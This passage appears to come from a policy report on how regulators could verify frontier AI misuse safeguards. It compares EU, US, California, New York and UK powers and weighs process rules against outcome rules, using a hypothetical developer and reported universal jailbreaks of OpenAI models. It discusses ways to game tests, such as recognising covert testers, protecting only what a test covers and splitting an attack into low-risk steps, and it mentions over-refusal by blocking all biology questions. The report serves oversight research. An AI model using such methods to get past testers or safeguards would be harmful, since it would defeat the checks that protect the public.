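Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, evaluators might not be in place until mid-2028. By comparison, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 in about five months.

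Senators have also been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and had not yet published a text.

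### False statements and whistleblowers in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on developers to publish information and penalizes them for publishing falsehoods. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

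The law's definition of such an incident mostly requires actual harm, so a developer that found a universal jailbreak before anyone had used it would not normally have to report it.

The provision most relevant to safeguard claims bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

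If a developer's framework promised a biology classifier on every ordinary account, and staff knew the classifier had been off for a week, a later statement that the company had followed its framework could be illegal. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same statement would be much harder to prove false. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

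California gives no agency the power to test models or place staff in the companies that develop them. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, and this general power could extend to a developer's logs. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. This rule doesn't require them to keep a daily record of their safeguards.

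The law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic dangers or violations. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who maintains the servers might be the first to notice that a classifier had stopped, but these protections might not cover them. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation.

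A whistleblower is especially useful to an official who doesn't know what to ask for. Few officials would think to demand the records for a particular day unless someone told them that something had gone wrong then.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. European fines can be much larger, since 3% of yearly sales is $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

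Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. California's act requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an outside audit. State-required audits will help with the September question only if the auditor examines deployment records as well as the written framework.

Congress could weaken all these provisions. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft might override three state laws on frontier developers. The Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state AI laws. The three bills from December would let states keep stronger rules. If a federal law overrode California's ban on false statements without including a similar ban, officials could lose one of the few binding American rules that apply directly to public claims about safeguards.

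### Britain has testers without powers

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, open its files or answer questions. Reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might stop giving it access were serious because the institute could not have forced them to continue.

A legal right to test a model differs from a right of access to it, as British law on child-abuse imagery illustrates. Creating or possessing such images is a crime, so a researcher who checked whether a model could produce them risked prosecution. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The amendment removes the legal risk for authorised testers but does not oblige developers to cooperate. The children's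 charity NSPCC argued at the time that testing should be compulsory.

A similar permission could help people who test safeguards against cyberattacks, some of whom also risk breaking the law. It would not help anyone find out what was running on a past date.

Parliament has given such powers to other bodies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from online services, enter premises and commission expert reports under the Online Safety Act. But that law concerns illegal and harmful content on the services it covers, not whether a model would help someone build a weapon. For September 14, the institute could only ask the developer and could not compel a reply.

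### The powers side by side

| Power | EU AI Act | US federal order and accord | California | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Yes, of serious incidents | Voluntary | Yes, of critical safety incidents | Voluntary |
| Demand documents | Yes | No, though other agencies have general powers | Through the attorney general's general power | No |
| Test the system | Yes, under set conditions | By agreement | No | By agreement |
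| Enter or embed staff | No entry to offices, but up to employee-level access to systems | No | No | No |
| Punish false statements | Yes, in answers to official requests | Yes, under general criminal law | Yes, including public statements | No power of its own |
| Establish what was live on September 14 | Probably, if the records exist | Only with cooperation or a separate investigation | Possibly, if an investigation obtains the records | Only with cooperation |

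The EU has the strongest powers in the table, but its fines for misleading answers apply only to what a developer tells the Commission. California's ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer tells the public, so a misleading system card could cause a developer legal trouble there even if no official has asked it any questions.

None of the four columns includes a clear duty to keep a dated record of which safeguards applied to which accounts. Such a duty would be a small burden on developers, because they already need to know what they are running. The change logs and fingerprints described in the previous section would be enough if the law required developers to keep them for several years and made it an offence to falsify them.

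### Trade secrets, stolen models and captured regulators

Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over secrets such as classifier thresholds, because government files sometimes leak or end up in court.

The EU's July rules address the risk that litigation will expose business secrets. The European Commission must generally keep these secrets confidential, but a developer it accuses of breaking the law has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. Only named outside lawyers and experts may see the unredacted files, and they must not pass the contents to their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. A company that wants confidentiality may have to justify it document by document, which should discourage it from marking everything secret.

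Leaks are still possible under these rules, but the companies already show sensitive material to invited testers such as METR, so they evidently consider some of the risk manageable. An official who wants to know about September 14 needs to see much less than those testers do. A log can show that the classifier was on, which version it was and which accounts it covered without including the threshold.

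Security is a harder problem if officials ask for the weights. An inspection could make misuse far easier if someone stole the weights from a government computer. The July rules require access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must assess an outside expert's security before appointing them. Officials can best protect the weights by examining them on the developer's machines, and only when no lesser form of access would answer their question.

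Under its new powers, the Commission can have a developer turn off the logs of what inspectors do, but only as far as is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without those logs, the developer may be unable to tell when someone has stolen an inspector's credentials. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own log, or by having a third party keep one that the developer could see only after a suspected theft.

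Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can start while legislators are still writing the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Strict rules can also serve large companies if smaller competitors cannot afford to comply, which is one argument for making duties depend on a developer's size, as the original FRONTIER Act did.

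Supporters of regulation reply that voluntary oversight gives the companies even more control. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits and standards set by the government (ARI, 2026). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also wanted the law to require independent monitors inside the companies. He noted that the idea had come from the companies themselves.

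A company can't refuse a mandatory audit, but the auditor still has reasons to please the company, and the regulator still needs people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for a developer or hope to. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission applied this strictly, it could exclude experienced testers such as METR and SecureBio. But such contracts don't automatically disqualify a tester, so the Commission can still appoint one who has them if nobody else has the skill.

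A captured regulator can also do less damage if its job is to demand specific records rather than to judge whether a model is safe enough. An official making that judgement can favour a company in ways that outsiders would struggle to detect. Demanding the log for a particular day leaves less room for favouritism, because another official, a court or a legislative committee can later ask for the same log.

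## Verification under process rules and under outcome rules

Even an official with strong legal powers needs a rule to check the developer against. If the law tells developers to test their safeguards and keep records, the official can demand the records. If the law only forbids weak safeguards, the records may help explain a failure, but someone has to find the failure first. Legal scholars compared these approaches in food safety, chemicals and pollution long before anyone proposed them for AI.

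Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule in *Management-Based Regulation*. A technology-based rule prescribes a particular device or step. A performance-based rule limits the result, such as the amount of pollution, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own hazards, plan how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan. Outcome requirements for safeguards are performance-based. Most process requirements are management-based, because they require a developer to look for weaknesses and fix them but don't specify which classifier to use.

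Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company generally knows better than the government how to prevent the harm it might cause. The best kind of rule depends on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. If it can measure results cheaply, a performance-based rule usually works well, since each company can look for the cheapest way to comply. If companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe the technology. If neither condition holds, the theoretical case for management-based rules is strong.

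Misuse safeguards seem to meet neither condition. The leading developers build them from similar parts but change those parts often. The most important result, the harm that safeguards prevent, can't be observed, and even a rough substitute such as the time needed to find a jailbreak takes experts to measure. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based rules for AI in general, partly because general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform performance test, but they accept that an AI braking system could take the same test as any other brakes. A safeguard stack falls between a general-purpose model and a braking system. Its job is narrower than the model's, so testing it against a standard is more reasonable than testing the whole model, but unlike brakes, it faces opponents who keep looking for ways to defeat it.

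Showing that a safeguard fails can take little work, because one successful jailbreak is enough, but showing that it holds takes much more. An outcome rule may therefore suit a poorly informed regulator who wants to catch bad products, but not one who wants to certify good ones.

### One developer under two rules

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a new model in April. A process rule requires it to have independent experts attack its safeguards before release and after every material change, to fix any severe findings, and to keep records. An outcome rule requires only that the live product have no universal jailbreak that experts can find within 100 hours.

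In March, Larkfield pays a red-teaming firm for 300 hours of work. The firm reports nine weaknesses, and Larkfield rates two of them as severe. It retrains a classifier, the firm confirms that those two attacks no longer work, and the model goes on sale.

In June, an official checks whether Larkfield followed the process rule. She reads the contract, the firm's time sheets and report, and the record of the fix, then interviews two of the testers and asks why Larkfield considered the other seven weaknesses minor. After a week, she concludes that Larkfield complied.

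Her colleague checks the outcome rule, so he doesn't need to know what happened in March. He buys some accounts and gives a team of experts a list of prohibited requests. After 60 hours they have a jailbreak that works on nearly all the requests. He correctly finds that Larkfield has broken the outcome rule, and her finding on the process rule is also correct.

If the team had found nothing in 100 hours, he would have learned much less, only that this team would need more than 100 hours to find a jailbreak. Another team might have found one in 30.

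| | Process rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Contracts, test reports, severity ratings, records of fixes | A working jailbreak, or a long search that finds none |
| Who holds it | Larkfield and the firm it hired | Whoever runs the test |
| Access | Files and staff | Accounts on the live product, and sometimes more |
| Skill | Auditing, plus enough expertise to question the severity ratings | Red-teaming, plus enough expertise to judge whether an answer is harmful |
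| Repetition after a change | Read the new records, or a sample of them | Search again |
| Likely errors | Passing a company whose red team searched badly | Passing a weak product because the testers were unlucky, or failing a strong one because they were lucky |
| Ways to cheat | Forge records, hire a weak team, rate severe findings as minor | Recognise the testers, or protect only what the test covers |

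The two rules differ most in how much work it takes to repeat verification. Suppose Larkfield makes 20 material changes a year, and after each one the regulator has two teams search for 100 hours each, so that the result doesn't depend on one team's luck. This would take 200 expert-hours per change, or 4,000 per year. At $200 an hour, it would cost $800,000 a year, which a regulator of large companies could probably afford, but finding enough experts would be harder. If an expert works 1,700 hours a year, 20 such products would need about 47 full-time experts, more than METR's entire staff.

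Reading the records of 20 changes, at ten hours each, would take only 200 hours. But this comparison favors the process rule because it leaves out the red-teaming that Larkfield has to buy. If Larkfield's contractor tests each change as thoroughly as the regulator's teams would have, that testing also takes 4,000 hours. The process rule shifts the testing work to the developer, and it reduces the total hours only if it requires less testing.

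Frequent testing also makes it almost impossible to obey a ban on any discoverable jailbreak. The table is based on the assumption that the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of searching.

| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance that one 200-hour check finds one | Chance that at least one of 20 checks does |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 18% | 98% |
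| 10,000 hours | 2% | 33% |

Even if experts needed 1,000 hours on average to break Larkfield's product, ten times what the 100-hour rule seems to require, Larkfield would almost certainly violate the rule at some point in the year. The regulator would have to excuse some violations or write the rule differently.

### Are procedures easier to check?

The argument that process rules are easier to verify has three premises: procedures leave records, an official can check those records without attacking the product, and following the procedures makes the safeguards stronger. If the last premise is false, it hardly matters whether the developer followed the procedures.

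Procedures leave records. A 300-hour red-teaming project produces invoices, login records, messages and computing bills at two companies. Forging all of these consistently would take several people, any of whom might talk. Forgery is still possible, and Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of American food-safety rules who warned that companies had little reason not to falsify their records when whistleblowers lacked protection. But a more likely problem than forgery is a half-hearted search, which produces the same invoices as a good one.

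Food safety shows how hard this is to detect. In the late 1990s the US government began requiring meat and poultry plants to work out where contamination could occur and how they would control it. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. The department's inspectors were at every plant continuously and could see whether it was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An auditor at Larkfield could likewise confirm that the red team worked 300 hours without being able to tell whether it tried the attacks that a good team would have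 tried.

A duty to fix problems can also discourage a company from looking for them. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company that sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal an improvement worth $1 million. Before its cost, the study is worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the study has an expected loss of $100,000, and the company would rather not do it. Larkfield might avoid red-teaming for the same reason. The process rule therefore has to specify how thoroughly Larkfield must search for problems, and someone other than Larkfield has to decide which findings are severe.

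Without attacking the product, a verifier can use records to check when the red team worked and when Larkfield changed its classifier, but not how severe a finding was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the company's safety reasoner, and found six that worked on all six test requests. OpenAI judged these "not blocking", given their nature and its other safeguards, and released the model with a promise to fix them.

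What OpenAI did would not satisfy a rule requiring fixes for severe findings if the rule treats every universal jailbreak as severe and requires the fix before release. It might if the rule lets the developer take its other safeguards into account and make the fix later. People could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether OpenAI would have complied. An official who wanted to overrule the company's judgment would need to know how much harmful help the jailbreaks could provide, and might have to run them to find out.

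### When a commitment is too vague to check

A dispute over the same model shows a further limit of records. The dispute concerned safeguards against the model's own misconduct, such as deceiving people or sabotaging research, rather than misuse, but it raised the same problem of proof. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the watchdog group the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the company did not appear to have added the safeguards its framework required at that level.

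OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what the framework meant, and hardly at all about what OpenAI had done. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks would require. Even on OpenAI's reading, compliance depended on whether the model had an ability that the company said it could not test robustly, so it had relied on substitutes. Old drafts of the framework might show what its authors intended, but no record could show whether the model had an ability that nobody could measure well.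 The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The case also offers some support for process rules. OpenAI released the model on February 5, and within five days a group with no inside access had made a specific accusation that could be debated. This was possible because the framework and the risk rating were both public. Checking an outcome from outside in that time would have required a team of skilled hackers.

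Regular outside reviews might have exposed the ambiguity before it mattered. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its framework. In one version, the company or a firm it hires first translates each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The reviewer then tests a random selection of them. A promise by Larkfield to "respond appropriately to severe jailbreaks" could become three controls:

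- An engineer tries to reproduce each reported jailbreak within three days.
- Someone outside the product team rates its severity.
- The person who found it tries it again after the fix.

Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers list any commitments too vague to assess. For OpenAI's framework, such a list could have prompted a clarification months before the release.

The value of a review depends on what the reviewer sees. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at material such as organisation charts and board minutes. The firm could confirm from these that Larkfield has a safeguards team, but not that its classifiers are on. The most thorough version includes system logs and tests of live systems. Even then, employees may withhold what they know because they fear retaliation or benefit from a successful launch. The more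 ambitious versions take place every 12 months, and if Larkfield makes 20 changes a year, most of the configurations they cover will no longer be in use.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a company's framework and how the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A company that makes only weak commitments will pass a compliance review if it keeps them.

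### Does following the procedure make safeguards stronger?

The food-safety rules may have worked despite the violations. After the rules took effect, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Incomplete plans may still have been better than none, but the figures only compare the periods before and after, so something else may have reduced the contamination. The effects of a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals are similarly uncertain. The state reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but several nearby states without such a law also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Lazer consider these results encouraging but not conclusive.

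The best evidence that procedures help in AI is the UK AI Security Institute's view that strong safeguards come mainly from the effort companies put into building and testing them. But a company can complete every required step with little effort, and even serious effort may have limited effects. The institute found new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's repeated fixes.

Process rules are easier to verify than outcome rules mainly in the parts that reveal least about robustness, such as hours worked and reports filed. To judge whether the search was good and the severity ratings were right, a regulator needs much the same experts as it would for an outcome rule.

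### What a checker can learn from outside

A tester with an ordinary account can prove, without files or interviews, that Larkfield broke the outcome rule. Verifying a clear violation of an outcome rule therefore requires no inside access, but answering most other questions does.

The same safeguards could pass or fail depending on who counts as an expert and which team the regulator sends. The red-teamers who attacked GPT-5.3-Codex's safety reasoner averaged 229 hours per complete universal jailbreak. At that rate, a 100-hour search would find one about 35% of the time. OpenAI reports that the UK institute needed about ten hours, and if that was typical, the institute would almost never fail to find one in 100 hours. OpenAI also observed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while some less skilled groups found none.

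These two results also used different standards. The red-teamers' six jailbreaks worked on all six test requests. The institute's worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests when it could try each request up to 200 times. An ordinary customer who tried that often might soon lose the account. The outcome rule would have to say how many attempts are allowed, what share of requests a universal jailbreak must cover, and whether the time a banned tester spends opening a new account counts. If testers use accounts protected from bans, the developer needs to tell them when it would have banned them, because only the developer knows its thresholds.

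A tester also has to know when the product changes, and two versions can share a name, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a change log, a regulator who wanted to test every new version would have to guess when to test.

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, lists the burden of proving compliance among the features that can make one performance-based rule work very differently from another. If the regulator must prove a violation, Larkfield can sell a product that nobody has tested. If Larkfield must prove compliance, it will present its own red-team results, and the regulator will have to check how Larkfield got them. The outcome rule then requires much the same inspection of records as the process rule.

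Companies can also meet a performance standard in ways that defeat its purpose. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of medicine bottles. American regulators required bottles that children could not open, but many adults struggled to open them too. Some adults then left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The regulators eventually required bottles that adults could also open.

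Larkfield could similarly satisfy its outcome rule by blocking almost every question about biology, but legitimate researchers might then move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A limit on how many harmless requests the product may refuse would be the equivalent of the second bottle standard. The outcome rule also doesn't cover attackers who don't need a universal jailbreak. Someone could break a complex cyberattack into small steps that each look low-risk, which OpenAI lists as an "under-studied" risk. If this works, the attacker gets help even though the product fully complies with the rule.

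Developers may also cheat deliberately. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, Coglianese (2015) concluded in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". Testing through covert accounts gives some assurance that testers and customers get the same safeguards, but a regulator who suspects that testers get special treatment will eventually want to see the code that decides which safeguards each account gets.

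### GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 under both rules

By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 could have satisfied Larkfield's process rule. Outside testers attacked its safeguards before release, and OpenAI worked to mitigate what they found. OpenAI also describes retesting as part of its normal response to reported jailbreaks. An official would still have to check the records and decide whether firms that OpenAI chose count as independent.

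The same product would probably have failed the outcome rule, because 100 hours is a long time for a team like the UK institute's, which often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak. It might still have passed, because the institute had grey-box access and the regulator's testers might have only ordinary accounts.

This doesn't show which rule is better. The outcome rule would have blocked GPT-5.6 and many earlier products, since by the end of 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Some people would welcome that. Others would object that account bans and the difficulty of a real attack also limit the harm, and that security engineers would have lost a useful tool. The process rule would have allowed the release with safeguards that a skilled team could probably defeat within days.

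The wording of the rules matters more for GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute broke them, but a configuration error prevented the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI met the process rule if "fix" means that the developer took action, but not if it means that an independent tester tried the attack again and failed, because the records contain no such test. A sensible process rule would use the second definition.

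Under the outcome rule, nobody could say whether GPT-5.5 complied at launch, so whether it could be sold would have depended on who had the burden of proof. It would have stayed on sale if the regulator had to prove a violation, but its release would have had to wait if OpenAI had to prove compliance.

### An audited process with surprise tests

Regulators can combine process rules and outcome rules. Coglianese and Lazer describe how the Department of Agriculture added limits on E. coli and Salmonella to its planning rules and tested meat samples for both bacteria. Sampling alone was not enough, because inspectors could test only a little of the meat and some had to ship before the laboratory results arrived. Testing safeguards poses a similar problem, since a product may change again before anyone finishes testing the last version.

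Coglianese and Lazer also explain which practices need frequent checks. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator, but staff may clean the work surfaces only when an inspector is there. Similarly, an annual audit can confirm that a developer has built a classifier, but checking that it runs for every customer, every day, calls for surprise tests.

For Larkfield, a combined rule could work as follows.

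1. Larkfield pays for independent red-teaming after each material change and records the change in a log that the regulator can see.
2. The regulator picks four of the year's 20 changes at random, without warning. It audits the records for each one and has two teams attack the live product through covert accounts for 100 hours each.
3. If the teams find a universal jailbreak, Larkfield must fix it by a deadline and explain why its own red team missed it. The original finders then try again.
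4. Larkfield is penalised for false records, missed deadlines or too many jailbreaks in a year, but not for a single jailbreak.

The surprise searches take 800 expert-hours a year instead of 4,000. If Larkfield skipped the red-teaming for ten of its 20 changes, the four audits would have a 96% chance of covering at least one of those ten. If it skipped only two, the chance would be 37%, so the regulator would also need severe penalties or a source inside the company.

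Counting jailbreaks over the whole year makes the result depend much less on luck. Suppose the teams keep searching after each discovery, and Larkfield breaks the rule if they find four or more separate universal jailbreaks in the 800 hours. A product that takes 1,000 hours on average to break would fail in about 1% of years, while one that takes 100 hours would fail in about 96%. Under the original outcome rule with 20 checks a year, both would have failed almost every year. These figures assume that discoveries are independent, which is optimistic because one weakness often leads to several jailbreaks. The regulator would have to count close variants as one.

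Surprise tests also check the work of the paid red team. Coglianese and Lazer point out that when an outside auditor passes a company that turns out to have broken the rules, the regulator has to work out whether the auditor should have noticed. Suppose the surprise teams typically find a jailbreak in 20 hours, while Larkfield's contractor reported none after 300. An equally skilled team attacking the same system would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding nothing in 300 hours. The contractor must have been much weaker, tested a different configuration or barely searched, and the regulator can use the records to help work out which.

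A surprise test soon after GPT-5.5's launch could have supplied the evidence that the institute couldn't collect because of the configuration error. The regulator could have allowed GPT-5.6's release and then measured whether the average search time rose as OpenAI kept making fixes.

Combining process rules with outcome rules would burden developers with both audits and tests, and they could reasonably complain if the regulator prescribed every step while also holding them to a result. Coglianese and Lazer warn that very specific rules take away the flexibility that makes management-based regulation attractive. The regulator could let Larkfield choose its safeguards and set specific rules only for records, deadlines and retests.

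Staffing may be the largest obstacle. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate a plant's plan for controlling bacteria. An AI regulator would need auditors who can trace records and red-teamers who can defeat a frontier product's safeguards, and few people can do both. It could hire the red-teamers on contract if they weren't also working for Larkfield.
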